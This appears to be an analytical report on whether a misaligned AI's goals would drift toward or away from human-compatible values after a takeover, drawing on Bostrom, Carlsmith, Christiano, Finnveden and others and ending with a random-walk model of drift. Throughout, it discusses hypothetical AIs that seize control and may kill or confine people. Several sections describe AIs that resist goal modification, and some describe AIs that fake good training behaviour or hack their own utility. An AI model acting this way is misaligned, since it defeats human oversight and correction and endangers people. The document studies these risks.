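# Whether value drift in a misaligned AI would move toward or away from human-compatible goals

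## What value drift is and why a misaligned AI's goals might change

Value drift is change over time in the goals of an agent, its successors or a population of agents, whether or not anyone intended the change. AI safety researchers usually worry that a system with good goals might lose them. But a system that starts with bad goals could also drift, and it is much less clear whether to fear that or hope for it.

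Suppose a company trains an AI to run chemical plants, and the AI ends up caring about growing large, very regular crystals more than anything else. It becomes far more capable than its makers, gains control of the world's industry and weapons, and leaves a few million people alive on land it has no use for. It then builds a better version of itself, and each version builds a better successor. After a thousand generations, the systems in charge no longer care about crystals but about something else. Are the remaining people better or worse off because of that change?

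The crystal-grower is a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to pursue. Ordinary training could produce one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk, imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks from the owner, or several of these at once. All of these likings would get the barn painted, so training would not select between them.

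What the crystal-grower then carries out is a takeover: an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control of the future that humans cannot reverse. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the word as shorthand for total human disempowerment in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). Disempowerment is not the same as death, which is why it makes sense to ask what happens to the survivors. (Words like "care" and "want" describe what an AI steers toward. Nothing here depends on whether it feels anything.)

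We can picture all the goals an agent could have as a space in which similar goals lie close together. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes the space of possible minds in a similar way, with all humans in one small, tight cluster where the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An AI could be very far from that cluster, with no aim except to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Drift is then a path through goal space, and the question is whether a path that starts at a misaligned goal tends to approach the cluster of human goals. Getting closer might not be enough, since many writers hold that a slightly wrong goal, pursued hard enough, still produces a nearly worthless future.

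### Three ways goals could change

Some changes to an AI's goals would be mistakes. A damaged memory chip can corrupt a stored goal, but training is a more likely cause, because a new system can learn something other than what its maker meant to pass on. Long experience may also change the goals of a system that nobody retrains. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) describe an imaginary research agent that needs months of accumulated memory to do its job. It occasionally notices that its attitude toward some topic, such as democracy, has changed, and it does not know why.

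An agent may also deliberately revise its values after thinking about moral philosophy. Its existing standards guide the revision, and those standards may be nothing like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI fixes what it currently considers a flaw. In their example, this moves the AI away from human values, because an AI that began with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of new information.

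The mix of goals in a population of AIs can also shift without any single AI's goals changing. If 1 per cent of the AIs in charge have a goal that happens to make them multiply 1 per cent faster per generation than the rest, they will make up more than 99 per cent of the total after a thousand generations. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats AI values this way, as heritable traits that spread or die out.

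An AI that wanted to keep its current goals would have to stop all three causes of drift. Even if it copied itself perfectly, rivals that grow faster could still displace it, and if it eliminated those rivals, its own reasoning could still lead it to a new goal.

### The case for no drift at all

There is a respectable argument that a misaligned AI's goals would not change. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made it early, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which describes tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something counteracts them, including a tendency to protect their own goals. A later essay on his site, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist anyone who tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

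The reasoning depends on which goal the AI uses to judge the change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and is deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has the paperclip goal while it decides, so it picks the option that would lead to more paperclips, which is to keep that goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is more basic than self-preservation, since software can change bodies and copy itself without losing anything it cares about, as long as its goal continues.

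Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agent can choose, at every step, a new utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) for its future self. They proved that the power to self-modify is harmless to the original goal if and only if the agent foresees how the modification would alter its later behaviour and scores the future by its current goal. If V₀ is the current goal and s₁, s₂, … are future states of the world, an agent that maximises the expected total of V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + … has good reason to keep V₀. An agent that maximises V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, scoring each state by the goal it will have at that time, does best to adopt a goal that anything satisfies. Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can use one command to set its utility permanently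 to the maximum, and after that it needs only to stop anyone from changing it back.

Some philosophers dispute that means-end reasoning requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal makes no error of means-end reasoning, because it never fails a goal while it still holds it. The online debate about the paper centred on an example in which a woman named Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the wish to finish it unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall half-painted and no longer minds. A critic replied that her mistake comes earlier, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button. That reply seems right for any agent that plans ahead with its present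 goal. One of the three philosophers also granted that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, so the disagreement changes little about what to expect in practice. It does show that goal preservation depends on the kind of agent, so anyone who predicts it has to show that the AI in question is of the right kind.

Even such an agent would sometimes change its goals on purpose. Bostrom lists four circumstances: it wants others to trust its promises, others have preferences about its goals that it has reason to satisfy or frustrate, it has a goal about what goals to have, or storing part of its goal takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. Häggström adds a case in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip-maker and gives it an ultimatum to take up ecosystem preservation. Several of these cases require another party with some power, so an AI that rules alone would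 rarely face them, but a group of AIs that took over together might face them constantly.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the fullest case, in *AGI and Lock-in*, that an AI that wanted to keep a goal could do so for a million years. (By AGI, artificial general intelligence, they mean an AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) If a system stores several copies of its data and uses the majority value for each bit, the chance that random damage corrupts the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. With three copies, each of which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping a given bit, the majority is wrong about three times in a million; with five copies, it is wrong about once in a hundred million. To protect computation, a system can similarly run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware this takes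 grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Keeping copies in distant places guards against earthquakes and meteors.

That deals with corrupted data, but it does not stop a mind from changing as it learns. For this problem, Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards that an institution run by AIs could adopt. It could keep an untouched copy of the original mind and run it to judge each hard case. It could often reset its working systems to a tested state. It could also brief many copies of the judge in different ways and take a vote, which cancels out random drift. Finally, it could refuse to pursue any line of philosophy that seemed likely to unsettle its values.

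They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, which an institution could manage if it were willing to stagnate. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

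All of this concerns what is feasible for people who already know how to give an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, but some of their reasoning still applies. They expect their version of the alignment problem to be easier than the usual one because a dominant institution can ban competitors and take as long as it needs. A ruling AI could do both. Whether the crystal-grower could use these advantages depends on what kind of thing its goal is.

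### The case that goals would move anyway

The preservation argument assumes that an AI would have a fixed goal, separate from the general problem-solving ability that serves it. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) asked why anyone expects AI to turn out like that. He agrees that an agent with this structure would defend it, but that does not explain how the structure would arise. Humans surpassed the other apes without it, and our goals change over our lifetimes, often in ways we welcome. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and treats a plurality of values as something intelligence needs to stay adaptable in an unpredictable world. On this view, a very capable AI would have no reason to reduce its values to one.

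Present AI systems are neural networks, and they look more like the messy case than the clean one. Whatever goals they have are spread across billions of learned parameters and mixed in with their skills. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, in return for a fortune to give away at the end, while a machine keeps adjusting his neurons to make him a better stacker. Carlsmith doubts that the man would come out the same altruist with a remarkable skill, as he would if his values were stored separately from his skills. He would probably come to love stacking bricks well, because the habits that make someone good at a task are tangled up with caring about it.

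In another of Carlsmith's examples, the goal changes for no reason. An AI secretly wants paperclips and performs well in training only to survive it. It would perform exactly the same way if it secretly wanted staples, so training does nothing to keep the goal fixed on paperclips, and the goal can drift.

The difficulty is worse when an AI builds a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) imagines an AI that was rewarded for producing paperclips and came to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a more capable successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster, is rewarded for it, and ends up valuing casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but it is a disaster for the older AI because it does not share that AI's goal. The older AI could easily pass on its official objective, which is written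 in readable code. Its real goal is somewhere in its parameters, and it would have to find that goal before copying it into a different mind. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably for the models they build. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes how little anyone understands about how successive stages of training shape a model's final values.

Salib concludes that a sensible AI would recognize the danger and not build a successor until it had solved the problem. If he is right, a patient AI that ruled without rivals might not drift much. But he allows that even faster hardware could give a mind new priorities, and a group of AIs that watch one another for advantage may not feel able to wait. Policing would help up to a point. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, each with a random rate of defecting from its original goal, and removed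 the defectors that a detector could catch. The share of agents that kept their original goal still fell, but only logarithmically with the number of steps, because the fastest drifters were soon gone. The speed of the decline in a toy model like this depends heavily on how many very steady agents there are at the start.

A system whose goals have drifted would not want to revert to its old ones either. Salib points out that a successor with new goals has the same reason to protect them that its predecessor had to protect the old ones. The drive to preserve goals therefore slows drift without returning the system to its original goals.

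If these arguments are right, drift is most likely soon after a takeover, while the AIs in charge still have to train successors they do not fully understand. It becomes less likely once some system learns to read its own goals and keep them fixed. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a civilisation has a constant chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 1 per cent a year, the average wait is a century. The AIs' goals may therefore drift for only a limited time and then stay as they are.

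A misaligned AI's goals might never drift, in which case any surviving humans would live permanently under whatever the first AI wanted. If its goals do drift, one view is that they would almost never come to suit humans, because only a tiny fraction of possible goals do and random drift would be unlikely to reach them. The other view is that something in how AIs are made, how they think, or the nature of morality draws their goals toward ours.

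Choosing between these answers requires first saying which goals humans could live with, then working out where drift would lead if it had no direction. The next step is to compare that baseline with the drift researchers have measured in present systems, and then to consider the forces that might give drift a direction: the human text on which AIs train, an AI's reflection on its own goals, moral truth if there is any, and competition among AIs. Each force could be strong or weak and could push toward or away from human values, so the last step is to weigh them against one another.

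## Which goals would count as compatible with humans

Suppose an AI that turns galaxies into crystals has its goals drift until it also keeps one planet pleasant for the people who live there. A parent who wants her children to grow old would call that progress. But someone who hoped that humanity's descendants would spread through the galaxies and make something wonderful of them would still lose almost all of what they hoped for.

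We can judge the direction of drift against two targets. The survivable region contains the goals under which a controlling AI would leave humans alive in tolerable conditions. The near-human region is smaller and contains the goals under which the future would hold most of what humans would value after long thought with good information. The crystal-grower with its pleasant planet has goals in the survivable region but far from the near-human one.

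People who argue about AI takeover are often concerned with different outcomes. In the comments on his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he has thought little about whether humans might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because his main concern is to make the whole physical universe wonderful. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die.

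The survivable region may be much larger than the near-human region, because an AI only has to make a small exception for humans to be in it. To be in the near-human region, an AI has to do the right thing with nearly everything it controls.

### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that cared nothing about people would probably kill them, and Soares gives several reasons. Living things contain energy the AI could use. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth, even if it never attacked anyone. And people who have built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Soares doesn't expect people to be protected by being useful either. When cars replaced most horses, their numbers collapsed, and the horses that remain are here because some people like having them around.

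Christiano replied below the essay that Soares should put numbers on the gain. He guessed that an AI would get only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from speed, since industry that grows as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth liveable might delay the AI by about a month. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for or against humans would decide whether the AI kills them. Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach, and that keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth.

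A billionth of a very large number can still be large, though. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. A billionth of that is 20 galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, sparing humanity would mean giving up two trillion stars. Suppose an AI values crystals strictly in proportion to their number and also puts some value on each of eight billion human lives. It will spare them only if it values one life at least as much as the crystals it could make from 250 stars. At a trillionth, the figure falls to a quarter of a star per life, which is still more than slight care in the everyday sense.

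So the argument that an AI would spare humans because they need so few resources depends on the AI having diminishing returns. An AI that gained less and less from each further galaxy would lose little by giving up the last twenty. Humans have diminishing returns of this kind. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and sees many ways for it to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

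Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives greater intelligence and reflection, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved version of that thing. People who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and if an AI changed us in a similar way, the result might no longer be us. Christiano answers that people care a little about what actual cows want, beyond any pleasure they take in cow-shaped objects. Both argue by analogy with human kindness, since nobody has seen a powerful AI make this choice.

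In what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, Greenblatt estimates an about 85 per cent chance that the AIs in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether because they care or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15 per cent. His overall estimate is worse, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction and about half of all people dead in expectation, partly because the takeover itself could kill many. The 15 per cent figure is more relevant to people who have already survived a takeover.

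A sceptical reader accepted the outline of this reasoning but gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care even a little. He gave a 1 per cent chance that they would have learned to care in training, because engineers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. The framework does little to settle the question if two people can use it and reach estimates of 85 per cent and 15 per cent.

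An AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to spare them. If it were impatient, it might consider a month's delay a large loss. AIs in an industrial race might each fear that sparing people would make them lose. Or an AI might never get round to it, as human organisations neglect easy tasks that are nobody's priority. Which goals people could survive therefore depends partly on the AI's circumstances. For example, an AI might spare people if its rule were secure but, with the same goal, kill them in a war with rivals.

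An AI that cares more about humans is not always safer. If it valued preserving the human species and nothing else we value, it might keep people unconscious in sealed containers scattered through space, where they could not harm themselves. People would be better off under an AI that cared only about growing crystals and left them alone on an island it didn't want. Drift toward goals that involve humans could therefore move an AI out of the range of human-compatible goals.

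### Why a slightly wrong goal might ruin the future

Value fragility is the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values produces a future worth little by the standards of the right values. If this is true, only a tiny range of goals is close enough to human values to count as compatible. The best-known argument for it is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, which Carlsmith quotes and examines.

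Yudkowsky argues that humans value many different things, and that a powerful optimiser would have no reason to supply any of them unless its goal called for it, because making a universe good for humans takes resources that most other goals would use differently. He also claims that some of these values are essential, so that losing just one would leave the future worthless. Without our dislike of boredom, the future might be one perfect experience repeated forever. Without the wish for contact with reality, people might spend eternity in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, there might be a busy, flourishing civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything. He claims that more than one such loss could be this bad, but not that every loss would be.

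The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that human values do not arise in every possible mind, so an AI without them would have no wish to restore them. He concludes that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals. This matters for drift because, on this view, a wrong goal has no built-in tendency to correct itself. The report later considers whether reflection or some other force could supply that tendency.

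Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for fragility. It is a version of the principle that a measure stops working once people optimise for it. Two ways of scoring the world can agree across all the cases we normally meet, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the world that scores highest on the wrong measure is no better by the right one than a world picked at random. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to the San Francisco area's trains. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

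Something similar happens in image recognition. A network may identify ordinary photographs very well, but when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates one of its units, they tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns. A good match between the network's classifications and ours can therefore fail under extreme search, though this doesn't show that the same would happen to a capable AI's idea of a good life.

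Carlsmith distinguishes fragility, the claim that even small differences in values would be disastrous, from the claim that slightly different minds would still have different values after reflection. People often conflate the two, but either could be true without the other. Reflection might lead a wide range of minds to the same values even if any remaining difference would be disastrous, or it might leave everyone with small differences that hardly matter. Fragility concerns how close a drifting AI's goals must get to ours, which is a separate question from how close reflection would bring them.

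He also thinks the argument needs optimisation that is in some sense extreme. The usual example, an AI that wants only paperclips, makes fragility look more obvious than it is, because paperclips are nothing like human values. In ordinary situations, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of all three would behave much like one with the right ideas, and it is unclear how hard it would have to optimise before their behaviour diverged. An AI might also have several goals that a modest amount of resources would satisfy, or rules about how to act that don't require maximising anything. But an AI that values many things may still not value the things we do, just as a group of AIs that divided up the universe might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins.

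The argument from extremal Goodhart would also apply to humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in similar ways, yet at the extreme one wants a universe full of bliss and the other might prefer an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the repeated perfect experience or the pleasant illusions that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy all value. If every small difference is fatal, then most humans are as bad as paperclip-makers by each other's standards, and the near-human region shrinks to one person's values at one moment. Carlsmith does not believe this, and expects that a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they had control. If he is right, the region is wider than that, though how much wider is still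 an open question.

### What makes two goals close

A toy model in Stuart Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* shows how much depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Suppose the right goal, U, has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and scores a world by whichever component scores lowest in it. Let V be the same goal without autonomy.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources, and each unit adds one point to the component that receives it. An AI that maximises U puts 10 units into each of the 100 components and scores 10. An AI that maximises V puts nothing into autonomy and about 10.1 units into each of the other 99. This raises its score on V by about 1 per cent compared with an even split, but reduces its score on U to zero.

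The written descriptions of U and V differ by one item in a hundred, but Armstrong argues that the goals are far apart because the best world for V is a terrible one for U. Other errors are harmless. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where W is an arbitrary extra goal whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If x is the best world for U and y is the world this AI chooses, then U(y) + W(y) is at least U(x) + W(x). W can differ by at most 1 between the two worlds, so U(y) is at least U(x) − 1. This loss is negligible when a good world scores in the thousands.

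One reader objected to the model on the grounds that an AI could produce something as a by-product without valuing it, as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide. Armstrong replied that of all the molecules that could exist, industry mass-produces very few. Another reader found the scoring rule strange because it would reject a thousandfold improvement in nearly every component if the weakest one fell by a thousandth of a per cent. Few people value things that way. The model assumes that every component is essential, but that is the part of Yudkowsky's argument that most needs support.

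The researcher Katja Grace challenges the fragility argument on other grounds. The standard examples of fragility involve a person who writes down a list of values and forgets one, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A machine learning system that has learned from many pictures of faces gets some details wrong, but what it produces usually looks very much like a face. She suspects that learned values would likewise contain errors but remain close to human values. She also doubts that an AI would take over so suddenly that nobody could correct its mistakes. That second point doesn't help once a takeover has happened, but the first still applies, especially to an AI that tried to learn human values and got them a little wrong. An AI that only pretended to share them to get through training could have a very different goal.

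Her critics replied that "a little wrong" means nothing until we say how to measure the distance between goals. Two ideas of happiness that seem nearly identical to a person could be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and two that seem very different could be close together. We can make the question precise by finding the world that scores highest on an altered goal u′ and checking how well it scores on the right goal u. The answer depends on how u′ differs from u, which worlds the AI can reach, and how thoroughly it searches them.

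The kind of difference matters because two errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. Near the best possible world, moving a distance d in some direction lowers value by about ½λd², where λ measures how sharply value falls off in that direction. A move of 0.1 lowers value by 0.01 if λ is 2, and by 1, a hundred times as much, if λ is 200.

Armstrong's model behaves this way too. If the AI keeps autonomy but misjudges the importance of every component by up to 1 per cent, it will still divide its resources almost evenly, and the score on U will fall by no more than about 2 per cent. The same values are therefore fragile to the loss of a component but robust to small errors in all the weights. A useful measure of how far an AI has drifted must reflect how its goals are changing. A single step could be ruinous if its successors tend to lose whole values, but if they only shift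 the balance between values, the AI could drift a long way and still produce a good future.

### When the parts of a good future multiply

In an essay from MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if humanity avoids catastrophe, it will find it hard to reach a future close to the best possible. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one we could feasibly achieve. They define these fractions by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future is worth 11 per cent of the best if you think it exactly as good as a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction.

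In Moorhouse and MacAskill's simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are ten factors and an AI achieves 80 per cent of the ideal on each. The future is then worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the best possible, whereas averaging the factors would give 80 per cent. To keep half the value, the AI would have to score about 93 per cent on every factor. One very low factor can also remove most of the value from a future that does well on everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.02.

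This fragility is less severe than Yudkowsky's, because small errors reduce value gradually and no single error has to eliminate it. But the conclusion depends on multiplying the values of different goods rather than adding them. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the example of someone whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression, and whose overall wellbeing may be closer to the average than to the best. Multiplying is a reasonable model for some goods, but adding seems more natural for others. For example, a world with great music and mediocre food does not lose most of the value of its music.

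"No Easy Eutopia" reaches a similar conclusion without the product model. It considers which moral views are "fussy", meaning that they count only a narrow range of futures as mostly great. On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. By this standard, humans would have almost nothing even if an AI gave them an entire galaxy.

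Other views put an upper limit on how much value humanity can add. Many of these are also fussy, even though a limit could make a modest future nearly as good as a vast one. If a view caps goods and bads separately, using as little as one part in 10²² of all resources for something bad could keep the future from being mostly great. The only easygoing views Moorhouse and MacAskill find are a narrow class that put a low limit on the balance of goods over bads, and they think these views have serious problems. Someone who holds such a view could regard a few well-run star systems as close to the best outcome. For that person, the near-human region might include some of the AIs that merely left humans a generous reserve.

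A future that achieves only a small fraction of what is possible can still be very pleasant. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such futures as barren, because our own world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A small set of outcomes can also be likely if something steers towards it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for them. The chance that an AI's goals fall in either region therefore depends on whether anything steers them, as well as on the region's size.

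### Futures that are good without being human

Both regions are defined by what an AI's goals would do for humans or for human values. The researcher Matthew Barnett rejects that standard, at least under total utilitarianism, which counts every being's wellbeing equally. On that view, an outcome's value depends on how many beings live satisfying lives, and those beings could be AIs. Barnett sees no contradiction in a civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers who enjoy their work. He considers a person's wish for a luxury watch no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and thinks satisfying either might be good for the one who has it.

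He expects consciousness to be common in sophisticated minds. He argues that octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, and that because their last common ancestor was a very simple creature that lived more than 530 million years ago, consciousness has probably evolved more than once. He also doubts that humans would use the universe in a way utilitarians would like. Most people spend their money on themselves and their families, and many would rather protect wild habitats than reduce the suffering of the animals in them. So he finds it unclear whether, by utilitarian standards, an aligned AI would produce a better future than an unaligned one. He still thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today and for anyone who wants the human species to continue.

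Christiano accepts part of this. He would call an unaligned AI a good successor if handing it the world were better than taking a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. His clearest candidate is a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation of a planet like ours, because its members would have acquired their values much as we did. He once guessed that good successors might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align AI, but added that more thought could change his estimate to zero or to above 90 per cent.

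But he insists that an AI whose welfare matters may still want worthless things. He says an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space and maximises something like profit is just as realistic as the picture of AIs as our children, spreading through space and making strange art. Some conscious experience might arise as a side effect, but if nobody is trying to create good experiences, he expects few of them compared with what the same resources could have produced. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because that would leave us free to decide later whether to hand the universe to somebody else.

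By Barnett's standard, an unaligned future could also be worse than an empty one. Pain may have evolved because it is an efficient way to control behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build enormous numbers of workers that could suffer, if such workers did the job better. An AI could leave every human alive and still do this everywhere else, or it could kill us all and fill the galaxies with contented minds. A utilitarian of Barnett's kind would want the AI's goals to drift toward the second outcome, while anyone who wants to survive would want them to drift away from it.

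## Modelling drift as a random walk

A simple model can test the pessimistic view that random drift would almost never reach a goal that suits humans. In this model, a goal is a point in a space with d dimensions, given by d numbers such as the weight an AI puts on crystals, on symmetry or on leaving living things alone. The human-compatible goals fill a ball of radius r, and a misaligned AI starts outside it, at distance R from the centre. Each change to the AI's goal is a step of length s, with every direction equally likely. The goal therefore follows a random walk, a path whose steps cancel out on average.

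The walk tends to move away from the ball even though each step is equally likely to go in any direction. Suppose the AI is 10 units from the centre and takes a step of 1 unit. Moving straight inward brings it to 9 and moving straight outward takes it to 11, but moving sideways takes it to √101, or about 10.05. A sideways step always increases the distance, and in a space with 100 dimensions, 99 of the dimensions are sideways. In general, if the AI is at distance D and takes a step of length s at an angle θ to the outward direction, its new squared distance is D² + 2Ds cos θ + s². The middle term averages to zero, so each step adds s² to the expected squared distance. If the AI starts at distance R, its expected squared distance after n steps is R² + ns².

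That doesn't prove that the AI never arrives, because the expected squared distance grows in the same way on a line, where an unbiased walk is certain to reach every point eventually. In a plane, the walk is certain to come as close as you like to every point. It can miss the ball forever only in three or more dimensions. *Math 639* (Hough, 2017), a set of university lecture slides that follow a standard textbook, gives the chance that it ever hits the ball as (r/R)^(d−2). The formula is exact for Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk as its steps shrink, and a good approximation when the steps are small compared with r.

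The proof in three dimensions uses the quantity 1/D, which stays the same on average while the walk is outside the ball. The walk runs until it either hits the ball, where 1/D equals 1/r, or gets extremely far away, where 1/D is almost zero. If p is the chance that it hits the ball, the average final value of 1/D is p/r. This must equal the starting value of 1/R, so p = r/R. With more dimensions, 1/D^(d−2) stays the same on average, and the same steps give the general formula.

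| Starting distance from the centre | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01r | 99% | 92% | 38% |
| 1.1r | 91% | 47% | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 2r | 50% | 0.4% | about 3 in 10³⁰ |

An AI that learned human values with very small errors could therefore drift into the ball even in 100 dimensions. The crystal-grower starts much further out, so it has almost no chance of reaching the ball unless the number of dimensions is small.

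### Whether the AI arrives in time

In unbounded space with d ≥ 3 dimensions, a walk that reaches the ball eventually leaves and never returns. The chance that the AI's goals are human-compatible after n steps therefore falls toward zero, in proportion to n^(−d/2) for large n. In three dimensions, quadrupling the number of steps cuts that chance to one eighth.

Goal space might have edges, since a physical system can store only a limited number of different goals. If an unbiased walk turns back at the edges, it keeps returning to every region, however small, but the fraction of time it spends in a region over the long run equals that region's share of the total volume. If the whole space is a ball of radius 2r with the human-compatible ball of radius r at its centre, that share is 1/2^d in d dimensions, which is 12.5 per cent in three dimensions, 0.1 per cent in ten and about 8 in 10³¹ in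 a hundred.

The first visit can also take a very long time. Suppose the AI starts at the outer edge of this space and each step is 1 per cent of r. On average, it reaches the human-compatible ball after about 50,000 steps in three dimensions, 2.5 million in ten, and 2.6 × 10³² in a hundred. Even if the AI's goals changed a million times a second, those 2.6 × 10³² steps would take roughly 600 million times the age of the universe.

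People might die out before the AI arrives. In the earlier case of unbounded three-dimensional space, an AI that starts at 2r has a 50 per cent chance of ever arriving. If people have a one-in-a-million chance of dying out at each step, the chance that the AI arrives while they still exist is about 39 per cent. If the risk is one in 10,000 per step, that chance is about 4 per cent.

The AI's goals must reach the survivable region in time and stay there, because a single excursion outside could kill everyone. Someone who cares mostly about the near-human region might accept a late arrival if much of the universe were still unused. If the AI eventually learns to fix its goals in place, their position at that moment matters most. After a long period of drift in a bounded space, the chance that they are in the right region is that region's share of the volume.

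### How many dimensions matter

Nobody knows what d should be. A large neural network has billions of parameters, but many changes to them would leave its goals as they were, and the changes that do affect its goals might mostly lie along a few directions, so d could be small. Even then, the AI's goals might not reach the ball. If they can drift only within a plane, they are certain to reach the ball if the plane passes through it, and otherwise can never reach it.

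The survivable region also may not be a ball. An AI might spare people as long as its concern for them exceeded some threshold, whatever it thought about crystals, symmetry and everything else. Then only one number matters, and because it follows a random walk on a line, it is certain to cross the threshold eventually, however far the other 99 numbers drift. If the threshold is 100 steps away, about half of such walks cross it within 22,000 steps, but 8 per cent still haven't after a million. The number can also fall back below the threshold later.

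More generally, if a region requires k of the numbers to be close to particular values and leaves the rest free, k replaces d in the formula. The near-human region probably has a large k, because a good future seems to need many different things to go right. The survivable region could have a small k, but the example of the AI that keeps people unconscious in containers suggests that concern for humans may have to be of the right kind as well as strong enough, and each further condition raises k. Under the random-walk model, a future that humans would think excellent is therefore much less likely than one they would live through.

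The steps may not be independent either. An AI's goals might keep moving in one direction for a while before they turn. Over long periods, this still resembles a random walk, but with fewer and longer steps. The drift is faster, but the chance of ever reaching the region of human-compatible goals hardly changes unless the steps become so long that the AI can jump over it.

An AI that tries to preserve its goals would take smaller or less frequent steps. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose desires are selected at random, and found that rationality still biases it toward keeping them. In the random-walk model, such a bias would make the walk take longer to reach the ball, but would not make it less likely to get there eventually.

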